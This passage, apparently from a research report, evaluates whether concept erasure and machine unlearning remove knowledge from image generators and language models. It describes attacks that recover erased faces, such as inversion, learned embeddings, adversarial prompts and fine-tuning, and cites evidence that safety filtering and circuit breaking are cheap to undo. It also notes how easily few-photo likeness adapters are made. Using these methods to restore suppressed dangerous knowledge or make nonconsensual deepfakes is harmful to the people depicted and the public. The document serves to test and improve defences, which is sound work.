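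TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the inversion by adding noise directly to the compressed picture. This makes the start more realistic, but on the random network it only cut false recoveries of Swift from 88% to 60%, and the energy constraint accounted for the rest of the reduction.

The constraint had much less effect on erased models. For STEREO, the success rate on Van Gogh's style rose from 44% with TINA to 46% with TINA+, while the rate on the tench fell from 72% to 66%. If those recoveries had also come from faint copies, the constraint should have removed them. Trained models seem to return the picture in some other way.

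### Is a random network enough of a control?

A random network can't draw any face or even remove noise from a photograph, while STEREO's edited model can still do both. The difference between 0% and 94% shows that TINA+ needs a trained denoiser, but the training that matters might be on faces in general and have nothing to do with Taylor Swift.

The energy constraint doesn't resolve this because, like the likelihood score, it depends only on the latent's overall size. Xiang and colleagues describe it as a weak check that rules out the worst cases. A latent of normal size could still contain enough information about the target picture for a model that draws faces well to produce the right one. Photo editors use inversion in roughly this way to reproduce a user's picture before changing it, and most of the people in those pictures aren't famous.

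A better control would test a model on a face that wasn't in its training data. The cleanest version would use a generator trained from the start without any pictures of Swift, which would be expensive at full scale. A cheaper version would run TINA+ on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with photographs of people who weren't in its training data. A celebrity detector couldn't identify them, so this test would need face-matching software to compare each result with the photograph. If TINA+ recovered these strangers' faces about 94% of the time, Swift's 94% would be almost no evidence of what STEREO left behind. If it recovered them 10% of the time, Xiang and colleagues would have a strong case. The TINA+ paper includes neither test.

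The differences between the three celebrities are hard to interpret. If the seed supplied everything, the rates should be similar for all three, as they were with ESD. STEREO lowered the rate to 46% for Musk but hardly changed it for Swift. It may have removed more of the model's information about Musk, or it may have damaged that model's ability to draw faces in general. Running other people's pictures through the same erased models would help distinguish these explanations.

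The nudity results in *VisualErase* add to the doubt. The paper uses a stricter judge than the earlier studies and reports that TINA+ succeeded 42% of the time on the unedited model and 39% to 48% of the time on models edited with eight different methods. Its success rates were highest against STEREO and SalUn, even though those two methods almost completely stopped text-based attacks under the same judge. One would expect a test of surviving knowledge to find at least some difference between the edited models and the unedited one.

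The celebrity results show that STEREO's models can still produce these faces with enough help, but they don't establish that the models produce Swift's face any more easily than a stranger's.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* applies several tests that give the model different amounts of help, to tell whether an erasure only avoids a concept or destroys the model's ability to draw it. If the ability is destroyed, the prompt should still guide the picture towards the concept, but the model produces something similar.

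The study covers ten objects and three artistic styles, but no people. Besides familiar methods, it includes gradient ascent and task vectors. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the concept. The task vector method trains a copy to do better on the concept, then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction. In the completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finishes the picture. In the noise test, the program adds extra random noise after every step. Every column of the table except the last shows how often a classifier found the erased concept.

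| Method | Name only | Learned embedding | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
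| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The completion results are informative even though the tester supplies part of the picture. Given the same kind of partial picture, the UCE model completes it with the erased concept 62% of the time, and the gradient ascent model does so only 3% of the time. The partial picture alone can't explain that gap, so the models themselves must differ. The difference might be general damage rather than more complete erasure, since gradient ascent also made the model much worse at unrelated concepts.

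The noise test gives the model the least information, only the erased name and random disturbances, with no photograph or learned embedding. ESD-x still produced the concept in 31% of cases and ESD-u in 28%, compared with 4% and 1% for the name alone. Some of the increase may come from selection, because the researchers tried several noise levels and kept the picture closest to the concept. But STEREO and gradient ascent stayed below 3% with the same selection. This is good evidence that the concept survived in UCE and both versions of ESD.

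Inpainting is the least useful of these tests. The researchers hid part of a picture, had the erased model fill it in, and ran the classifier on the whole picture, including the part they had supplied. Classification rates were between 62% and 69% for every erasure method, compared with 78% for the unedited model. A classifier given most of a church will often label the picture "church" whatever fills the gap. A CLIP score for the filled area alone separated the methods better, with STEREO at 22.7, UCE at 26.9 and the unedited model at 29.5.

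As the erasure became stronger, models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one consistent replacement, as expected if the concept had been destroyed, while those erased with ESD drew more varied pictures. The two categories don't fit every method, though. STEREO seems to destroy the concept in the embedding and noise tests, but models erased with it drew the concept in 21% of pictures after a ten-step head start.

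The same tests could give quite different results for faces. A half-finished portrait of Swift may already show her hair, pose and the outline of her face, and a model that had lost only its knowledge of her could still finish it using its general ability to generate portraits. A model that had lost its knowledge of parachutes would have less related knowledge to help it complete a picture of one. The noise test would probably transfer best to faces, because it adds no information about anyone's appearance.

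### Erasing from pictures instead of names

*VisualErase*, from October 2026, tries to remove what the TINA+ attack finds. Five of its six authors also worked on TINA+.

The method trains on pairs of pictures. For Swift, the researchers took 50 pictures of her and used an image editor to replace her face with that of an invented person, keeping the pose, hair, clothes and background much the same. During training, the program adds noise to the picture of Swift and teaches the model to remove it in a way that leads to the edited picture. The target for the noise prediction is

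$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z_{\text{edited}}}{\sigma_t},$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the Swift picture, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of picture and noise. Suppose one number is 1.0 in Swift's picture and 0.4 in the edited one, the true noise is 0.5, and the proportions are 0.8 and 0.6. The noisy value is $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$. Ordinary training would aim for a prediction of 0.5, which leads back to 1.0. VisualErase aims for $(1.1 - 0.32)/0.6 = 1.3$, which leads to 0.4.

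The model learns this target with both the original prompt and an empty one. Another term keeps its predictions for the edited pictures close to the original model's, to limit damage to everything else.

Swift is the only celebrity in the paper's tests.

| Test | No erasure | ESD | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 56% | 12% | 0% | 4% |
| P4D | 100% | 98% | 0% | 4% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 100% | 98% | 0% | 8% |
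| Concept Inversion | 84% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| TINA+ | 100% | 96% | 94% | 6% |

Two other word searches, PEZ and MMA, never succeeded against VisualErase, so the highest success rate against it was 8%. Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded eight times in total. The paper shows all eight pictures and argues that none looks like Swift, which would make them errors by the celebrity detector. This is plausible because the detector has to rank someone on its list first. However, the authors judged the pictures themselves, and they don't give the same explanation for the roughly three successes behind TINA+'s 6%.

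The drop from 94% to 6% answers part of the objection to image inversion, because VisualErase's model still generates good images. On ordinary captions, its FID was 13.8, compared with 14.0 for the unedited model and 18.3 for STEREO. The model works well even when TINA+ fails to recover Swift from it, so TINA+ can't recover just any picture from any working generator.

But VisualErase trains the model under nearly the same conditions as this test. TINA+ inverts pictures with an empty prompt, and VisualErase trains the model to turn noisy pictures of Swift into someone else when the prompt is empty. In an experiment on Van Gogh's style, TINA+ succeeded 66% of the time against a model trained with only the original prompts and 2% of the time against one trained with only the empty prompt. The model may have lost Swift's face, or it may have learned to replace it under the test's conditions.

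A small change to the test could help tell these apart. Weng and colleagues also inverted pictures with neutral prompts such as "image", and recovered the erased object more than 70% of the time from all three methods they tested. The same test on VisualErase would show whether its protection extends beyond the empty prompt. Inverting pictures of other celebrities with the same model would also be useful, because a model could have a low FID on everyday scenes and still be unable to reproduce anyone else's face.

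## Can photographs or further training put the person back?

Erasure changes what a generator can produce from its training, but users can still supply the missing information. If someone gives an erased model a photograph of Taylor Swift, the model can take her face from the photograph. A name filter also misses the request if the prompt asks only for "this woman" on a beach.

Users can supply a face by attaching a picture to a request, or by training the model further on a set of pictures.

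### How a picture takes the place of a name

In one common design, an image encoder turns the reference photograph into embeddings, much as the text encoder does with words. Each cross-attention layer then adds a contribution from the photograph to the one from the prompt:

$$\sum_j a_{ij} v_j + \lambda \sum_m b_{im} u_m$$

The first sum is the usual one over text tokens. In the second, $u_m$ are value vectors computed from the photograph, $b_{im}$ are position $i$'s attention weights on them, and $\lambda$ sets the photograph's influence. The generated image can therefore combine a beach described in the prompt with the face in the photograph.

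UCE edits the matrices that process the text, so it would not change the second sum. Methods that edit the rest of the denoiser might weaken the likeness, but probably not by much if the model can still draw a wide range of strangers.

Bariach and colleagues describe inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of an existing picture. If the user masks everything except the face, the model generates a new body and background without having to draw the face.

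Newer services build these abilities in. According to *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), Meta's Muse Image model can combine people, clothes and places from many reference pictures, and can search the web for references it lacks. In Meta's examples, it searches for things like furniture and scientific diagrams. A service that also looked up people's photographs could draw someone who wasn't in its training data.

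### Teaching a model a new face

Personalisation techniques train a generator on a few pictures of one subject. They differ mainly in how much of the model they change.

Textual inversion, the technique behind the Concept Inversion attack, changes the least because it trains only an embedding. The result therefore depends heavily on what the model can already generate.

DreamBooth, a technique from Google, changes the weights themselves. It links a rare token to the person in the photographs by reducing

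$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{person}}, t)\rVert_2^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z'_t, c_{\text{class}}, t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

The first term is ordinary training on the photographs $z$. The second also trains the model on pictures $z'$ of a general class, such as "a man", so that it doesn't start giving every man the same face. Selective Amnesia keeps training the model on other prompts for a similar reason while removing a person.

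Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which MACE uses to erase people, can also add them. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA.$$

A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 numbers. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, together they have 6,144, about 1% as many. The resulting adapter is a small file that people can share separately and add to their own copy of the base model.

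An adapter also needs far fewer pictures than the several hundred a generator needs to learn a face in its original training. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that many people who shared adapters reported using as few as 20 photographs, although some of the most popular models used about 200. One tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a consumer computer. These figures come from the creators, and the researchers did not test them because they chose not to generate any images. The figures are plausible because adapter training repeats the same few photographs many times, whereas 20 pictures in LAION would be a tiny share of billions.

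Personalisation also works on models that have had concepts erased. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) used DreamBooth to restore erased concepts with little training, and concluded that erasure often leaves the underlying representations largely intact. But DreamBooth can also teach a model subjects it has never seen, so the result would be stronger evidence if the erased concepts came back after much less training than new ones needed.

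### Faces that come back by accident

Developers often train an existing model further to improve its pictures or add subjects. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that this can restore a model's ability to depict people who had been erased from it, even when nobody intends that result. They call the effect concept resurgence.

Researchers used seven methods to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then trained each edited model for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities, including Amy Winehouse and Jimmy Carter. After this training, they prompted the models with the erased people's names and ran the GIPHY celebrity detector on the resulting images.

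| Method | Erased people recognised before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

SDD and SalUn had not erased the celebrities very well to begin with, but for EraseDiff the share of recognisable pictures rose from zero to more than two-thirds. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share rose from 29% to 93% for ESD and stayed below 1% for UCE.

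None of the 250 pictures showed an erased person, so the faces that returned must have come from information still in the edited models. This is better evidence that the information survived than image inversion, where the tester supplies a picture of the face.

UCE's stability is surprising, because learned embeddings bypassed it easily. Evidently, an edit can survive later training even when other inputs can still produce the face. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE lasts because it maps the name directly to a more general concept within the cross-attention layers. Erasing 100 people with UCE can also damage everyone else's likeness, but this probably isn't the main reason the erased faces rarely returned, because the rate at which they returned also stayed below 1% when only five or ten people were erased.

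Training on portraits of one person can restore a model's ability to draw another. Suppose a certain weight helps the model draw celebrity portraits in general, and the edit suppresses Jennifer Aniston by lowering it from 1.0 to 0.4. Training on portraits of Winehouse may push the weight back towards 1.0, because a higher weight reduces the error on those portraits, and Aniston's face may return as a result.

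Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed this effect in a simplified, linear denoiser and derived the bound

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}} \nabla \mathcal{L}_t \rVert \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}.$$

The left side is the size of the training signal in the directions the edit cleared. On the right, $1-\alpha_t$ grows with the amount of noise, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the new training and the erased concept. With $\alpha_t = 0.36$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the signal is at least $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.16$.

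The paper concludes that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable, but its experiments are more convincing than its theory. The bound doesn't quite support the conclusion, because $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap in any direction of the new training. If even one direction is unrelated to the erased concept, $\gamma$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

The effect doesn't require much training. After MACE erased ten celebrities, they began to reappear within 20 steps of further training, and in a separate run, training on 50 pictures brought the recognition rate to 16%. A developer would therefore need to repeat the erasure test after every update. Someone who adapts an open model could also restore erased people without noticing. However, the further training in this test used celebrity portraits, and training on landscapes or furniture might disturb the erasure less.

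### People the model never knew

Erasure does almost nothing to protect private individuals whose names the model never learned, but a reference photograph or an adapter can let the model reproduce their likeness as well as a film star's.

Hawkins and colleagues found that people had already shared 34,439 such models, tagged "Celebrity", on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, and about 80% were LoRA adapters. Almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, but one user had uploaded 975.

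Not everyone tagged as a celebrity was famous, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a request on Civitai for a model of a private person with no significant online presence. These requests, called bounties, offer a reward for the best model or picture. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) notes that they let users get what they want without the skill or time to make it.

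Hawkins and colleagues also looked more closely at over 2,000 likeness models on Civitai and Hugging Face, another sharing site. Women were the subjects of 96%, and none of the descriptions mentioned the person's consent. Many models on Civitai had tags or descriptions suggesting sexual use. Such pictures can seriously harm private people. Bariach and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people depicted in sexual deepfakes suffered at work and when looking for jobs.

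The study doesn't measure how many images people made, and it leaves out models that their creators kept private. It does suggest that many users add faces that a base model lacks. About 29% of the FLUX models in the sample were of identifiable people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion models. If FLUX's developer removed names from its training captions, as some users suspect, many users have trained the people back in. Hawkins and colleagues give another explanation, that FLUX produced better pictures and cost less to adapt. Both explanations may be true.

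### Removing likeness models from sharing sites

Civitai used to allow most of these models. In May 2025, its *Policy Update* announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, famous or private, even inoffensive ones. Civitai called the change a requirement for continuing talks with payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, temporarily restricted models of celebrities under the same pressure from payment processors.

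404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, citing research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. Users had organised to save copies, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models, up to a tenth of the total, on Hugging Face under generic names that hid their purpose. Civitai's ban probably still made the models harder for casual users to find.

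In *Monet*, a newer study, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for models advertised for uses that the sites' policies prohibit or restrict. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947, of which 935 offered likenesses of real people. That number can't be compared directly with the earlier count of 34,439 likeness models. The researchers searched for keywords from the sites' policies and kept only models whose descriptions clearly advertised a harmful use, so they would probably miss an adapter with a generic name. About 12% of all the models they found were still available after a ban on their original site, though most of those were for sexual content in general, not real people.

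To enforce a ban, a site has to know whom a model depicts. Names, tags and sample pictures reveal this only if the uploader includes them. The site could run the model and look at the faces, but it would have trouble telling whether an adapter depicts a private person or an invented one. Copies of known files are easier to catch because sites can compare their digital fingerprints. Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms share information about harmful models and coordinate their enforcement. Sharing would help only with files that someone had already reported, and no site's rules affect an adapter that its creator never uploads.

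### Asking the person first

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. Some marketplaces have a version of this rule. The *Real Person Likeness, Deepfake, and AI-Generated Content Policy* of 3DExport, a site that sells 3D models, requires written permission from the person, and proof of that permission if the site asks. Such a rule may have little effect until someone complains.

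A consent check on uploaded photographs must show that the person giving permission is the person in them. A signed form isn't enough on its own, because anyone could write one. The service could compare the photographs with a live picture of the person consenting. This works well for users who upload their own face, but it is much harder for group photographs or for people the user can't or won't contact.

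Meta was unusually well placed to ask people for permission before letting others generate pictures of them. When it launched Muse Image on July 7, 2026, users of its Meta AI assistant could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated picture. Meta did not notify the account holder, who had to opt out to prevent this, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

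Here the service itself supplied the photographs. A person's public account could make up for gaps in the model's training data, like the one that had probably spoiled Meta AI's pictures of Zohran Mamdani, whether that person was a politician or a schoolteacher. The tag also identified the person whose likeness the user wanted, so Meta could have sent them a request through Instagram. OpenAI had already shown with Sora's cameos that an opt-in was possible.

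Meta said it had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Those protections restrict what an image shows, but critics objected to the use of the face at all. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA called for a clear opt-in, and the talent agency CAA wanted documented consent. Meta withdrew the feature on July 10, saying it had "missed the mark" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, Reuters).

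Meta withdrew only the tagging feature. Muse Image remained available in the Meta AI app and WhatsApp, according to Quartz (2026). The model accepts pictures of people as references, so a user could presumably still save a photograph from a public account and upload it. Removing tagging made that less convenient and stopped Meta from supplying the photographs, but it didn't give people control over pictures they had already made public.

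### Matching the finished face

Face matching compares the face in a generated picture with stored photographs of people the service has agreed to protect. Like other output checks, it doesn't depend on the wording of the request, so it also covers likenesses that come from reference images and adapters, as long as the service checks the picture before delivering it. A service can also check uploaded photographs this way before generating an image.

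Either check needs a reference face. Public photographs are enough for a president or a film star, but private people would have to register by giving facial data to a company whose product they may never have used, and perhaps to each of its competitors too.

A long list also causes false matches. Suppose a service protects 10,000 people and the software wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons. About 1% of generated faces would then falsely match someone on the list. If the service made 4 billion images a week, OpenAI's stated output, and a tenth of them contained one face, it would wrongly flag about 4 million images a week. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but let through more pictures in which age, make-up or a drawing style had altered a protected face.

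A match also doesn't show whether the person agreed to the picture, so the service needs a record of consent. Otherwise it would block people from making pictures of themselves. Someone who runs an open model with a downloaded adapter at home can leave out the check, even if the person in the pictures has registered with every major service.

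## What does this show about removing knowledge from models in general?

Erasing a face is one case of machine unlearning, the attempt to remove something a trained model has learned. Developers also want to remove private details, copyrighted text or dangerous technical knowledge from language models. Tests on language models are often easier to interpret than tests on faces, because a question can have one right answer and nobody has to judge a likeness.

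A claim that a model has lost something can mean very different things.

| What the removal achieves | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests fail | Ask for the person or fact directly |
| No input succeeds | Search for any prompt, embedding or seed that brings it back |
| Relearning costs as much as first learning | Train the edited model on the material and compare the cost with that for a model that never had it |

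The last row is the retraining standard, which requires an edited model to behave like one trained from the start without the data. Most published erasure results concern the top row. For example, UCE stopped Brad Pitt's name from producing his face, but a learned embedding could still produce it.

Testing can disprove the claim that no input will recover the removed knowledge, but it can't prove it, because nobody can try every input. The claim is probably too strong for image generators, since Rusanovsky and colleagues found ordinary-looking seeds that reproduced pictures of every concept they tested, after every erasure. The retraining standard is more useful because it compares two models instead of requiring one to fail on every input.

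### The same outputs from different weights

A model can stop producing something and still relearn it very quickly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by starting from the best behaviour that unlearning could achieve. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

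Judged by its answers, the bilingual model had now lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps, it learned Korean much faster than the model that had never known it. The same happened with arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, was about as slow to learn the missing skill as the model that had never had it.

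A made-up network with only two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is their product, $ab$, and the right answer is 5. A model that has learned the answer might have $a = 5$ and $b = 1$. Unlearning could set $b$ to 0, which makes the output 0. A model that never learned the answer might have $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, so its output is also 0. If both are then trained to reduce the error $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 5)^2$, each step changes $b$ in proportion to $a$. With a learning rate of 0.02, the first step raises $b$ to 0.5 in the unlearned model and to 0.01 in the other. Both models output 0 before this step, but afterward the unlearned model outputs 2.5 and the other outputs 0.001.

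### Recovering facts the attacker doesn't have

Relearning tests have a weakness, which is that the training may simply teach the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around it. They began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization began in 1948. If it had begun in 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost the date would end up with the same weights after unlearning, apart from chance differences. In symbols,

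$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original weights, $U$ the unlearning method, and $I$ the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another.

To estimate how much information unlearning leaves in a model's weights, Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of various events. They then retrained it on 628 questions about these facts and tested it on another 157. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when an unrelated one did, so any improvement on the 157 had to come from information still in the weights.

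They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta. For facts learned in the model's original training, the unlearned model, once retrained, reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. That figure slightly exaggerates the recovery, because guessing gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the original scored 70%, for example, a model at 88% of that would score 61.6%, and its margin over guessing would be 81% of the original's. Even so, most of the information had survived unlearning.

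A negative control used invented people with random birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on questions about the rest, so the procedure doesn't produce much false recovery.

In similarly designed experiments on concept resurgence, training on portraits of some celebrities brought back others. In both cases, it seems that the edit had suppressed a whole group together, and that undoing the suppression for some members undid it for the rest.

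Deeb and Roger's method can miss hidden information. If an edit hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence that the information survived, but a low one is weaker evidence that it is gone.

### Relearning tests in 2026

Newer methods are much better at keeping models from revealing forgotten material when asked ordinary questions. *BLADE* (2026) tested its method on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and used a judge model to score how much of the forgotten material remained in the answers. Its method scored 0.01, where lower is better, while seven others scored between 0.6 and 1.8. But the method did worse after the researchers trained the model on the forgotten material for one more pass.

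TOFU may also be an easy test. Researchers have to teach a model about the invented authors before it can forget them, and Deeb and Roger found that facts taught this way are easier to remove. Two of their three methods kept the recovery rate for the random birthdays below 35%. A method that performs well on TOFU could do worse on something a model learned in its original training, which is how image generators learn famous faces.

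Some methods do slow relearning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, report that most methods mainly change the dominant directions in a model's internal activity, and that further training easily reverses these changes. Their method concentrates on minor directions and resists relearning substantially better. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resisted relearning better than several older methods on the TOFU benchmark, though not as well as a model retrained without the data.

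However, a model can resist attacks because unlearning has damaged it, even if the knowledge hasn't been cleanly removed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 edited versions of a Llama model, using questions about biology and computer security. The attack raised accuracy by 27 percentage points in the version edited with RMU, a widely used method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject. Some other versions recovered very little, but only because unlearning had damaged them so badly that they no longer worked in general. Similar damage may partly explain why gradient ascent resisted nearly every attack in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, where it also removed many unrelated concepts.

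### Leaving the data out

If editing mostly suppresses knowledge, an alternative is to leave that knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter used a keyword list and discarded 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse on test questions about biological threats and about as well on everything else.

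They then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after training. Unrelated training had no effect on the filtered models, but training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful subjects.

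Filtering can also remove individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from language models, as a safe stand-in for harmful knowledge, while keeping their knowledge of biology. They replaced medical words and phrases in the training data with a placeholder. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was then only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, it was as good as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

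Rathi and Radford also measured how many tokens of medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one again. The model with its medical words replaced needed 13 times as many tokens as a model edited with RMU. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for the same kind of filtering. The two studies differ in subject, model size and how they measured recovery, so it is hard to say how much protection document filtering usually adds.

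Developers can also act partway through training. *DETER* (2026) cites evidence that suppression is generally more durable the earlier in training it begins. It also cites a finding that suppression can be much less durable than earlier tests reported when fine-tuning settings are stronger. Image researchers have encountered this problem too.

Filtering knowledge out of training data has been inexpensive to undo in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* at under $100 of computing time. In their own experiments, they left viral proteins out of the training data for protein sequence models. This hurt performance on viral proteins and hardly affected performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. But training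 on the missing data restored even the largest model's performance for less than $80.

O'Brien and colleagues expected good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. The public datasets and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But anyone can quickly find the 20 or so photographs of a film star that an adapter needs.

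### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract, even though they lacked the facts themselves.

A reference photograph does the same for an image generator by supplying one face to a model that already draws faces well. Filtering cannot stop this unless the developer also removes a language model's general ability to read about biology or an image generator's general ability to draw people.

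Circuit breaking did better than filtering on this test. Models with circuit breaking were less likely to give the right answer even when the prompt contained it, because the safeguard disrupts how they process the subject, wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. None of the combinations held up when a user first trained the model further and then supplied the abstract.

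*VisualErase* trains an image model to turn Taylor Swift's face into someone else's. A model trained this way might similarly resist reproducing her face from a reference photograph. Suppression may therefore be more useful than removal when the request itself supplies the information.

### Copying an edited model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues' experiment with a random-weight model suggests distillation as a third option besides editing and filtering. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to copy the outputs of an existing one. If the existing model has unlearned something, its outputs no longer contain it, so the student has little chance to learn it. The student also starts from random weights, so it inherits no hidden traces of what was unlearned.

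The researchers applied three standard unlearning methods to their small models and distilled each result into a new network. The new networks were much harder to retrain on the removed skill than the edited models they had copied, and in some cases were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. The quality of the initial unlearning mattered, as one method, RMU, had already damaged addition and subtraction, and the network distilled from its result was less robust than the others.

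Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the edited model instead of replacing it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{edited}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ scales them, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the edited model is lost. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 with a random counterpart of 1 becomes $0.2 + 0.06 = 0.26$. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the new model to copy the edited one. Larger values of $\alpha$ slowed relearning, but the repair took longer. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of perfect data filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

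These results came from small models and skills that were clearly separate. On Gemma 2 2B, a general-purpose model from Google, the method again slowed relearning, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by nearly 5% on average. Other robust methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they didn't train the repaired model for long enough.

Deeper removal therefore seems possible after training, but it takes a lot of computation. If the same proportions held for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours to train, distillation would need between 90,000 and 120,000 GPU-hours, whereas Ablating Concepts takes five minutes. A company might accept that much computation once, perhaps when it was distilling a smaller and faster model anyway, but probably not for each person who asked to be removed.

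### Deleting photographs and preventing pictures

A person who asks a company to "remove" them from an image generator may object to its use of their photographs, or to the fake pictures it can make of them. These objections call for different measures. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that research on unlearning often confuses removing data from training with suppressing unwanted outputs.

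Suppressing a model's outputs doesn't satisfy a demand for deletion. A filter can block every picture of a person even though their photographs remain in the training data and still affect the model's weights. Some laws may require deletion, though how the European right to erasure applies to trained models is still in dispute. Courts have accepted suppression in other settings. In 2019 the European Union's highest court required Google to hide certain links from people searching a name within the EU, without necessarily deleting the information behind them.

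Removing pictures of a character from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model can't draw it, either. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its developers left out unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the data still included people's own photos from places like Disney World, and the model can draw something that looks very much like him.

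The same example shows a problem with the retraining standard, because someone has to decide which data to remove. When a person asks for deletion, the company would obviously remove portraits, but it must also decide about family pictures that show other people and crowd scenes with the person in the background. If it removes too few pictures, the model may still learn the face, but a broader removal also deletes other people's photographs. Two companies that make different choices could both retrain from scratch and end up with quite different models.

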